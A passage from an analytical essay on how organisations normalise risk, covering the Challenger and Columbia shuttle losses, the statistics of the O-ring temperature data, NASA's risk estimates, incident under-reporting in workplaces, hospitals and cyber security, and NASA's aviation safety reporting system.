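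### What the temperature data supported

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 31°F (−1°C) at launch. The coldest earlier launch had been 51-C, at a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers wanted to postpone, and managers and engineers at three sites discussed this by telephone for nearly three hours.

The participants looked at a plot of the seven flights with damage to field joint O-rings. The points formed a rough U. Flight 51-C, the coldest, had the most damaged rings, but 61-A, the warmest at 75°F, had the second most. They concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Whoever drew the plot had left out the flights without damage, believing they contributed no information.

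| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The middle column alone shows damage in both warm and cold weather. The last column shows that nearly all the warm flights came back clean and none of the cold ones did. (The Commission counted 20 warm flights because it included the one whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

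35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004

That calculation slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cutoff between warm and cold was chosen after looking at the data. The stronger leak test could also explain the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it for field joints. But in the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. The same calculation for those flights gives a probability of about 1%, so the leak test does not account for the pattern.

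Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, carried out a fuller analysis with the 23 earlier launches. They used logistic regression, which needs no dividing line. If p is the probability of damage, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

and a negative b means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They found strong evidence of such an effect, both when they counted damaged rings and when they recorded only whether a flight had any. They then estimated the probability of a catastrophic field joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% at 60°F.

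The 13% estimate is much less certain than the existence of the effect, because it extends the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest launch on record and relies on further assumptions about how damage leads to catastrophe, which had never happened. The Commission also overstated the evidence when it said that damage was almost certain below 65°F. All four flights below that temperature had damage, but that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 47%.

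Even so, by these estimates a launch at 31°F would probably have succeeded, and managers might then have treated 31°F as within the range that experience had shown to be safe. Waiting for a warmer day would have greatly reduced the risk, but the joint would still have been unsafe. At a 2% risk per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle reaches about one half after 34 flights.

The U shape depended heavily on one flight, 61-A. In *Challenger*, a teaching note that reprints part of the 1989 paper, Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if that flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

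Thiokol's engineers had a physical reason to expect more O-ring damage in the cold before anyone plotted the pattern. Thiokol had named cold as a possible cause in February 1985, and its engineers then compressed O-rings between metal plates and measured how well the rubber followed as the plates moved apart. At 100°F it kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Without this evidence, a sceptic could object that the statisticians knew to examine temperature because the Commission had already blamed the cold. NASA recorded many things about each flight, and among 20 irrelevant ones, one would on average show a "significant" link with damage at the 5% level. However, the engineers lacked tests of the whole joint in the cold, and Thiokol's final recommendation called the temperature data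 inconclusive.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke apart when it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and another crew of seven died.

The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to strike the vehicle, just as they had not expected gas to reach the O-rings. But foam may have come off on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). NASA already planned and budgeted to replace heat-resistant tiles between flights, so staff came to treat foam damage as part of the same maintenance. They classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. The Board compared this experience base to an "elastic waistband" because it expanded to hold each larger departure from the design.

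The most dangerous pieces came from a ramp of foam at the left bipod, part of the structure that attached the shuttle to its tank. That ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable images. In October 2002, on STS-112, a large piece hit one of the boosters. NASA had formally classified earlier bipod losses as in-flight anomalies. This time managers assigned only an "action" and twice postponed its deadline, eventually to a date after Columbia's flight. Engineers had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

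Engineers concluded that the foam strike on STS-112 did not threaten flight safety, because it had caused no serious harm and another that large was unlikely. Engineers had also argued in 1985 that such cold weather was unlikely to recur. The lack of serious harm is weak evidence of safety, since even ten harmless losses of foam would be compatible with a one-in-four chance that the next one would destroy the shuttle.

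The foam record differs from the O-ring record in two ways. The Board found no series of documents showing growing alarm among engineers, and it did not describe foam losses from the bipod as becoming more frequent. It called the STS-112 strike the first known one of its kind in ten years. NASA seems to have rated the danger from foam too low from the start, rather than missed a rising trend.

The Board's agreement with Vaughan is less independent than it looks, because she worked on its staff as a researcher and writer. Its account of the O-rings also contains an apparent mistake. The Board wrote that NASA had demoted the joint from the highest level of criticality to a lower one for parts with a backup. According to the Commission's history, NASA moved the joint up to the highest level in December 1982, and some documents kept the old label. The mistake makes the two histories look more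 alike than they were.

### Gambling, groupthink and fine-tuning

The simplest alternative to Vaughan's theory is that managers knew the danger and gambled because they were under pressure to launch. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, reports the Commission's view that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That view supports the alternative only if managers actually knew, because they could not have gambled on a danger they were unaware of.

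NASA was under pressure to keep launches on schedule. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, a NASA official waived the rule that the joint needed a reliable backup. Two colleagues said that NASA had approved the waiver so the launch could go ahead, although the official denied any connection. When Thiokol's engineers proposed a temperature limit the night before Challenger's launch, Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch.

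Vaughan agrees that such pressure mattered, but argues that it shaped what managers believed rather than leading them to ignore a danger they recognized. Her best evidence is that NASA stopped flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, even though stopping disrupted the schedule. Managers who cared only about the schedule would have flown with those faults too. However, managers who knowingly took risks to keep the schedule might also have stopped for large risks and flown with small ones. The comparison therefore shows that managers thought the O-ring risk was small, but not whether they reached that belief honestly.

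They followed the rules, but that does not settle the matter either, because the rules let them waive almost anything. The problem was also less well known than Vaughan suggests when she writes that everyone at the agency knew its history. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal". But someone at headquarters who had never heard about the erosion could not have gambled on it.

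The strongest evidence that managers knowingly gambled would be a private note in which one of them put the chance of disaster high and approved the launch anyway. Vaughan's theory is more credible because she arrived at it after searching the archive for misconduct. The surviving warnings came from engineers. Roger Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that if a field joint failed as the 51-B nozzle joint had, success would be a "jump ball". Robert Ebeling told colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. Neither man had come to see erosion as normal, so Vaughan's theory describes the official position better than it describes everyone's beliefs.

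*Groupthink* is Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they suppress their doubts. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) applies it to both disasters, alongside normalization of deviance. Groupthink fits one moment in the Challenger teleconference. After Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice, a Marshall official asked if anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

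Groupthink poorly fits the Challenger teleconference, whose 34 participants belonged to two organizations in three places and had been arguing openly for hours. Engineers later testified that they had stayed silent because management's authority intimidated them and they lacked the data to object further, which suggests that rank, rather than friendship, kept them quiet. Before Columbia's re-entry, by contrast, engineers at several centres discussed the foam strike freely for days, and managers still kept to their earlier view. Groupthink can explain a bad meeting, but it does not easily explain why NASA accepted O-ring damage over more than four years and many separate reviews.

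In 1988, William Starbuck and Frances Milliken offered a theory closer to Vaughan's. They argued that success leads organizations to *fine-tune*, meaning that managers conclude a system has more margin than it needs and trim the margin to save time or money, until something breaks. A 2005 article by Larry Heimann describes a similar cycle, in which an organization first guards against unsafe actions and, after a quiet period, starts eliminating precautions that seem wasteful.

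Managers who fine-tune alter the hardware, staffing or procedures to make them cheaper or faster, whereas managers who normalize deviance may leave the system the same and change their view of what its faults mean. NASA did both. It fine-tuned when it cut safety staff while flying more often, and when it treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle after only four test flights. But Vaughan's theory of normalization fits the O-rings better, because their joint was flawed from the beginning and the change that most increased erosion was a stricter safety test.

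Normalization is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Engineers who discover that a part tolerates more wear than they expected should revise the limit. The difference depends on whether they understand why the part survived and whether they based the new limit on tests it could have failed. NASA made a real attempt at this in its laboratory work on eroded rings, but the Board concluded that in both cases engineers understood what was happening but never why. A review that had to restate the original requirement and list every departure from it since the first flight would at least have shown how far the limit had moved.

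### Hindsight and the cases nobody studies

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who had read how an obscure historical conflict ended judged that ending more likely, given the evidence available beforehand, than people who didn't know the ending.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board replied that a player knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers believed that it was safe to fly. It argued that anyone who reads the O-ring table now knows which part failed, but the managers saw the entries one flight at a time, among many other anomalies on an experimental vehicle. The reply accurately describes what they believed, but it does not show that the belief was reasonable. The counts of damaged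 and clean flights and the results of the cold tests were available before the launch.

Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias, although investigators still choose which ones to quote. Dillon and colleagues used a less selective source in 2013, counting the anomalies NASA staff had reported on every shuttle mission. The number fell over time before each disaster. They suggested that staff had stopped reporting problems they now saw as normal. Staff may also have fixed some of the problems, and a count of reports can't fully separate the two explanations.

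The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Researchers study normalization mainly where it ended in disaster, because inquiries into disasters publish the records. Suppose that one organization in 50 is heading for a disaster, and that 90% of those have let their standards drift. If 20% of the other organizations have drifted too, then about 8% of drifting organizations are heading for disaster, and drift is a useful warning sign. If 80% of the others have drifted, the figure is only 2.2%, barely above the 2% for all organizations. Case studies of disasters can show how common drift is among organizations heading for disaster, but not how common it is among the rest.

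*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), the broadest survey of the research, covers 33 studies of high-risk industries, including health care, oil and gas, rail, aviation and firefighting. Production pressure, poorly designed procedures and a lack of bad consequences after shortcuts were among the themes that recurred in all the main sectors. But only three of the 14 health care papers discussed how people become used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries.

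Most of the 33 studies, however, were conceptual articles, case studies or analyses of existing accident reports and legal claims. Sedlar and colleagues classify 21 as based on secondary data but refer to "the remaining 13", which adds up to 34, so the exact split is uncertain. They did not grade the quality of the studies, one person did the coding, and they call their model untested. Because they searched for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, finding its themes in every sector shows that authors in many industries find the idea useful, but not that the process is equally common in all of them or that it causes accidents.

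None of the studies in the review is described as comparing organizations that drifted into disaster with similar ones that drifted but had no disaster. A few do observe drift in ordinary work. Australian train drivers, for example, had changed how they interpreted caution signals so that trains could move faster, and on some routes they rarely drove without a caution showing. According to another paper in the review, shortcuts in oil and gas seldom lead to serious accidents. If drift is this common and usually harmless, finding it in an organization is weak evidence that a disaster is coming. A project at the University of Aberdeen has since checked the review's model against real incidents, but this check also leaves out the organizations where nothing went wrong.

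In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI companies. They chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because those cases have unusually full records, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They are less careful with the 33 studies, which they cite as consistent evidence from every sector that drift is part of how organizations manage risk under competition.

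NASA's files could supply some of the missing comparisons. The agency listed hundreds of critical parts and its reasons for accepting the risk of each, and most of those parts never caused the loss of a shuttle. Researchers who did not know which parts had failed could record how often NASA relaxed the limits for each one. If NASA relaxed them just as often for parts that never caused serious trouble, the history of the O-rings would still explain how Challenger was lost, but relaxed limits would be a poor predictor of future accidents.

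## How warnings weaken on the way to senior managers

Senior shuttle officials told the Presidential Commission that they had known nothing about the trouble with the booster seals. Feynman (1987) had learned of it in a day, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefed him before the Commission's first meeting, and the second line of his notes mentions scorched O-rings.

Before an incident can affect an official rating, someone has to record it, pass it on, summarize it with other reports and judge what it means. Directors can still see a threat growing if a constant share of incidents reaches them. If they hear about one incident in ten and incidents double, they should hear about twice as many. They will miss the growth if staff report a smaller share as incidents multiply, or if the reports that reach directors have a fixed length. For example, a board paper with room for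 three incidents will describe three whether the company had 30 or 300 that quarter.

### Incidents that nobody records

British employers must report deaths and certain injuries at work. HSE, the national safety regulator, compares their reports with a survey of workers and estimates that employers report only about half of reportable non-fatal injuries to employees, but almost all deaths.

The full totals are much further apart. In 2024/25, 680,000 workers said they had been injured, while employers reported 59,219 injuries (HSE, 2025). If employers report half of the injuries they should, full reporting would raise their total to about 120,000, so most of the gap consists of injuries they don't legally have to report. The trends also differ. HSE puts the rate workers report at 2,070 injuries per 100,000, similar to the rate before the pandemic, whereas the rate employers report has been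 falling and is now 209. Serious injuries may have become rarer while minor ones did not, or employers may be reporting a smaller share. Someone who sees only the employers' reports will conclude that work is getting safer and can't check whether it is.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), traced harm to patients through the hospitals' own reporting systems. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), reviewers had examined the care of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. In 2023, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those cases. They had failed to capture 49% of the 266 and had definitely captured about 35%, while the remaining 16% were unclear.

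OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and in other cases said that reporting was not standard practice. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, since a known side effect of a necessary drug is not a mistake. But if staff don't log the side effect, the hospital can't notice when it becomes more common, and nobody above them can review their assessment of the threat.

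HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* notes that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and hospitals reported five. With only 15 cases, the true share of required reports that hospitals make is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be much above 60%.

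Better recording can also raise an incident count substantially. TechTarget reports that in 2012 the same office found that hospitals missed 86% of harm. If the two figures are comparable, the share captured rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%. A hospital that harmed the same number of patients throughout would have recorded 2.5 to 3.6 times as many incidents.

Some managers hear about incidents that are never logged. DSIT found that among British businesses that identified a cyber breach or attack, 81% told their directors but only 62% kept an internal record. A log would add little in a firm of five people, where the director may have opened the fraudulent email. But without a log, directors of a larger firm who hear about incidents one at a time have to rely on memory to notice an increase.

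### Knowledge held in separate places

Diane Vaughan's term *structural secrecy* describes how division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Specialists understand their own part of a system but may not know which of their findings would matter to another department. The higher managers rank, the less time they have for each subject, so they depend on subordinates to select what they see. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for health workers, lists this scattering of knowledge as one cause of the disaster and the habit of explaining away unwelcome test results as another.

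The Commission put more blame on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history, it concluded that managers at Marshall and at the booster's manufacturer had failed to inform senior shuttle officials of the hazard. NASA could replace managers who held information back, but if the structure was the cause, their successors would do the same. Feynman's findings lend some support to the structural account. He found that engineers raised the seal problem at the reviews before each launch, where it competed with every other reason for or against flying, and that between launches nobody discussed whether a repair was making progress.

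Reports also failed to reach people within the Commission itself. Feynman sent his findings on the shuttle's reliability to the Commission's executive officer, who promised to show them to everyone. Feynman later learned that his fellow commissioners had never seen them. The officer explained that he had meant the staff, but the staff hadn't seen them either.

Information can also be scattered across several organizations. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner used official inquiries to argue that disasters typically follow an *incubation period*, when events that contradict the accepted view of a hazard accumulate but people overlook them, misread them or see only some of them. One of his cases was a 1968 crash at Hixon, Staffordshire, which killed eleven people when a train hit a road transporter carrying an enormous transformer over an automatic level crossing.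 Railway engineers knew that a train could arrive less than half a minute after the warning lights came on, and the haulage crew knew how slowly their load moved, but nobody put the two facts together.

After a crash, investigators know which two facts to combine. Before it, an organization with 100 departments has 4,950 pairs of departments whose reports someone could compare, and nearly all the comparisons would turn up nothing. Turner's theory is more useful for explaining why people miss warnings than for deciding where to look for them. It does suggest checking where one group relies on an assumption that only another group can test, as when the railway assumed that vehicles would cross quickly.

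### What reaches the board

In its latest survey, DSIT asked medium and large businesses that brief their senior managers on cyber security what the briefings contain. Management of cyber risk was the most common subject, at 79%, followed by investments (69%), types of attack detected (66%) and staff skills (64%). Only 61% included the number of significant attacks, so about two in five leave out the figure that senior managers would need to notice that attacks are increasing. The true share leaving it out could be higher, because interviewers read out the list of subjects and respondents may have said yes too readily.

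Briefings have also become less regular. The share of medium businesses that update senior managers at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%, though with 296 medium businesses in the sample, the fall was probably only just statistically significant. Another 16% update them after each breach, and only 5% never do. But an update after a breach describes that breach, so directors may never see the year's incidents together. Among businesses of all sizes, the share with a board member responsible for cyber security rose from 27% to 31%, so boards were not simply losing interest.

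Summaries can drop the uncertainty from a finding even when they keep the finding, and a single colour on a risk matrix leaves out even more. Feynman describes a page of recommendations at the end of a NASA report on the seals. One bullet point called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical", and another stated that, according to existing analysis, it was safe to keep flying. The analysis was a computer model of how hot gas erodes rubber, and some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as its curve predicted. An official who read only the bullet points would have had no reason to suspect this.

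### How NASA arrived at 1 in 100,000

NASA had good data on how often solid-fuel rockets fail, but its official estimates of the failure rate were far lower. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, starts from the work of Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety during launches, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes other estimates, drawing largely on a 1989 magazine investigation.

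| Estimate | Basis | Chance that a booster fails |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier solid rockets | 121 failures in about 2,900 flights | 1 in 24 |
| Feynman, for mature designs | The same record without early design errors | 1 in 50, or perhaps 1 in 100 with special care |
| First study for the Galileo probe | Record of earlier boosters | 1 in 40 |
| Figure NASA used in that study | "Engineering judgment" | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 |
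| Air Force review | Record of earlier boosters | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center | Internal safety analysis | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA needed the Galileo study because the probe carried plutonium, which a launch accident could have scattered. Analysts collected the failure data, and NASA then replaced the result with an assumption at least 25 times more favourable. The Air Force's reviewers complained of "no quantitative justification at all" and thought the study's sponsor had apparently directed the change.

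NASA set the record aside because the earlier rockets had carried no people. The shuttle did, so NASA said its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA could reasonably expect engineers to take more care with a vehicle that carries a crew. That care might justify halving the failure rate, or dividing it by five, but NASA had no evidence that it justified dividing it by a thousand. To demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100,000 from outcomes alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, and it had flown 24. If each of the two boosters had a 1-in-100 chance of failing on each flight, there was a 62% chance of flying 24 times without a booster failure, so the shuttle's own record was not grounds for rejecting the older data.

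The estimate influenced decisions. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. NASA officials told him the shuttle was too safe to need them.

Feynman worked out his own estimate of the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved. Marshall's engineers put the total risk at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Engineers also disagreed among themselves, as those at Rocketdyne,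 which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000.

Feynman recalls asking three Marshall engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. The engineers each wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had also trained as an engineer, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said the engines were 100% reliable, then revised this to a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Feynman and the engineers were equally astonished. Although the engineers worked with this manager, apparently nobody had ever compared their estimates with his.

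NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights. If the official risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of two losses would have been about one in a million. After Challenger, NASA's analysts estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100, which is consistent with two losses in 135 flights. The records NASA held in 1985 could not justify the official figure, so NASA was underrating the threat whether or not booster failures were becoming more common.

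NASA did better with its flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and programmers treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin. Feynman found that standards had not slipped there, although managers had begun to suggest cutting back the tests because the software so rarely failed them. The software managers had the same leaders and launch schedule as the booster managers, so hierarchy and deadlines do not make bad estimates inevitable.

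### Deadlines and the burden of proof

*Production pressure* is pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors not to stop and investigate. Feynman thought it had led NASA to lower its standards through a series of plausible arguments, and his best example is a set of turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. The usual aviation rule lets a part run for half as long as two test samples have run without failing, and it counts a crack as a failure. NASA's earliest known crack had appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule would have put the limit under 700 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. In later tests, cracks appeared as early as 1,150 seconds. Some officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Challenger was due to fly with an engine close to the limit, so a lower limit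 would have disrupted the schedule.

Feynman conceded that the officials might be right. Three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. But a schedule gives people a reason to look for reassuring arguments like this one, and no reason to look for counterarguments.

Pressure also affects which side has to prove its case. Jones writes that NASA's launch process required quantitative data to cancel a launch, and that the agency had no way to follow up on respected engineers' concerns without such data. When data are scarce, this rule alone can decide whether a launch goes ahead. After 24 safe flights, nobody could have shown from outcomes alone that the risk of disaster was above 1 in 100, or that it was below 1 in 10, so whichever side had to prove its case would have lost.

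Managers can't simply reverse the burden of proof, because every complicated machine has unexplained faults, and an operator that had to prove safety before each flight would never take off. They could instead ask engineers for a specific way a fault could cause a disaster, then pay for a test before requiring proof. Stopping may also add less time and expense than it seems. Jones summarizes a simulation of NASA's later plans for the Moon and Mars in which faster development saved little time, because it created so much rework, and made the design much less safe. An early emphasis on safety improved both schedule and budget because fewer problems turned up late in design and testing. This surprised the managers but not the engineers. How far these results apply to other projects depends on the model's assumptions.

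### The cost of putting a threat in writing

During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success at under 5%. According to Jones, the agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) also report that pessimistic estimates during Apollo discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis, and the agency was still working without it when the shuttle programme began.

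NASA also needed support in Congress for the shuttle. Feynman suggested that the agency had exaggerated how cheap the shuttle would be and how often it could fly, and that its leaders then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better, because they could make these promises more sincerely if nobody had contradicted them. He called this only a theory and said many people had told him why it was wrong. It would explain why bad news did not reach senior managers, but he had no document or testimony in which an official admitted to such a motive.

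Fear of lawsuits can also weaken warnings. If a company writes down that a product could kill someone and the product later does, the victim's lawyers can use the document to show that the company knew. Managers may therefore choose milder words for the register than they would use in conversation, and a researcher who reads only the register could mistake caution about lawsuits for ignorance of the danger. It is hard to know how common this is, because people who soften a document for legal reasons seldom record that they did so. Legal risk can also encourage companies to document hazards, because a company with no record of a hazard it should have noticed may look negligent, and a well-documented response is a useful defence.

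### Optimism about one's own organization

Even an accurate report may not persuade a manager who believes that serious incidents happen mainly to others. *Comparative optimism* is the tendency to rate one's own risk as lower than that of similar people. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated the good events as more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and the bad events as less likely.

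Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives in charge of information systems and found them unrealistically optimistic about security breaches. The executives were more optimistic when comparing themselves with distant organizations, with which they shared less information, than with closer ones. Their optimism was also related to how much control they thought they had over the threats.

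The link between perceived control and optimism appears in many other settings. *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005), an earlier study of computer users, cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which the correlation between the two was 0.49, which is large for psychology. If the link also holds within organizations, managers will be most optimistic about the threats they have spent most to control. Some of that confidence will be justified, because controls do reduce risk.

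People can show comparative optimism without underrating their own risk. A review cited by Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues concluded that the effect arises mainly because people overestimate the risk to others, not because they underestimate their own. An executive who correctly puts their own company's chance of a breach at 20%, but thinks the average company's chance is 40%, would still show comparative optimism. Many executives who believe their company faces a below-average risk are also right. In the British breaches survey, a few victims suffered far more cyber crimes than the rest, so well over half of the victims suffered fewer than the average number.

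Studies that compare beliefs with outcomes are more relevant. In one that Rhee and colleagues describe, 2,994 entrepreneurs rated the prospects of their businesses. About 81% put their chance of survival above 70%, and a third were certain of success, but fewer than 25% of such businesses survive. In another, technicians scanned the computers of 329 people and found more viruses and spyware than the users had thought were there.

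Evidence on organizations' security is more limited but supports the same conclusion. For *Perception deception* (2016), researchers interviewed 24 employees of a financial institution, from tellers to executives, and compared their answers with internal policies and examiners' reports. The executives overestimated how well prepared they were. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) reports that firms felt far better protected than their incidents and missing safeguards suggested, although they were more realistic about staff who use unapproved software. Reports in a small firm pass through few levels of management, so structural secrecy can hardly explain that result.

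### When senior managers are right to discount a report

Specialists can be wrong about the importance of their own subject. Fortune (2017) reported on a survey in which IT specialists put the average cost of a successful cyberattack at $19.2 million and senior executives put it at $11.6 million. The specialists might have been alarmist, or might have better understood all the ways an attack disrupts a business. The survey doesn't include actual losses, so we can't tell which group was closer. The executives knew some things the specialists did not. They spent more time with customers and investors, and worried more about the theft of customer data.

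A director who hears from ten departments, each wanting money for its own threat, has good reason to be sceptical. Suppose that one reported threat in ten is serious, and that specialists raise the alarm about 90% of the serious ones. If they also raise it about 60% of the harmless ones, an alarm means only a 14% chance that the threat is serious. If they raise it about 10% of the harmless ones, the chance is 50%. Directors in these two situations should respond differently to the same warning, and neither would be ignoring evidence.

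NASA's leaders had a reason of this kind to distrust risk analysts. After analysts put the chance of success at under 5%, Apollo landed on the Moon six times and lost nobody in space. The analysts may have been far too pessimistic, or their estimate may have been fair for the design at the time, and engineers may then have improved the design, partly out of fear. Either way, a manager who remembered Apollo could reasonably have doubted a new estimate and asked how the analysts had reached it, but that doubt doesn't support a figure of 1 in 100,000.

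Rational scepticism also justifies discounting the size of a threat more than its growth. If a security team always exaggerates threefold, a director should divide its estimates by three, but when those estimates double, the director's own estimate should double too. A director whose view stays the same while the team's incident count keeps rising needs another reason, such as a change in how the team counts.

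Competing threats are a better reason to give a risk a small budget than to give it a low probability. After Challenger, the National Academies recommended that NASA separate the two judgements, with specialist staff assessing the risk and line managers deciding what to do about it. A board can accept that a cyberattack has a 30% chance of happening and still spend its limited money on fire safety. DSIT's interviewees described choices like this, particularly in small organizations, where the economic climate had squeezed cyber budgets. If a risk register records only a priority, readers can't tell whether the board disbelieved the warning or believed it but had something more urgent to pay for.

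## Why the gap differs between industries

Airlines, refineries and hospitals all have deadlines and layers of management, but some respond better than others to early evidence of danger. Four features might explain the difference: how often people get clear feedback, who suffers when something goes wrong, whether staff can safely report a mistake, and whether outsiders investigate. The table gives a rough picture for the United States.

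| Industry | Feedback | Who bears the loss | Protection for people who report | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Frequent incidents, very rare crashes | Passengers and crew | Waived penalties for most honest mistakes | Independent federal board |
| Nuclear power | Regular equipment faults, hardly any core damage | Owners and neighbours | Operators must report listed events | The regulator screens every event report |
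| Orbital launch | A clear result soon after each launch | Customers, insurers, the launch company and any crew | Varies | Often led by the launch organization |
| Oil and chemicals | Frequent minor injuries, rare explosions | Mostly workers on site | Limited | Independent federal board for major accidents |
| Hospitals | Constant, but hard to tell apart from illness | Patients, one at a time | Legal confidentiality for some reports | No national board |
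| Cyber security | Constant attacks, some of which nobody notices | The firm and its customers | Limited | Rare |

Researchers have rarely compared official threat assessments with incident data across industries. They have mostly measured accident rates or numbers of reports, but an industry can become safer by buying better machines without judging its threats more accurately. Most of the evidence on why the gap differs between industries is therefore indirect.

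### What happens to an aviation report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but nobody else. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following May. But pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles each one:

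1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident or hazard, online or by post. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days.
3. If they see a hazard that could affect other flights, they send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix it.
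4. The analysts classify every report broadly, combine reports of the same event and choose some for detailed analysis.
5. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions, then codes the event using standard categories.
6. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of the report and deletes the details from its own records.
7. After a quality check, the coded report enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

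The strip is valuable because it can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation on record for five years and have filed within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA also bars its analysts from continuing to work for the FAA or an airline.

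By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. One of its 2023 alerts was about a navigation beacon where pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. NASA chose this example to show the system at its best.

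The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, the yearly total fell by 39%. The waiver also gives people more reason to report a broken rule than a hazard they couldn't be punished for. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on how common such reports are. ASRS is better suited to finding unknown hazards than to measuring whether a known one is growing.

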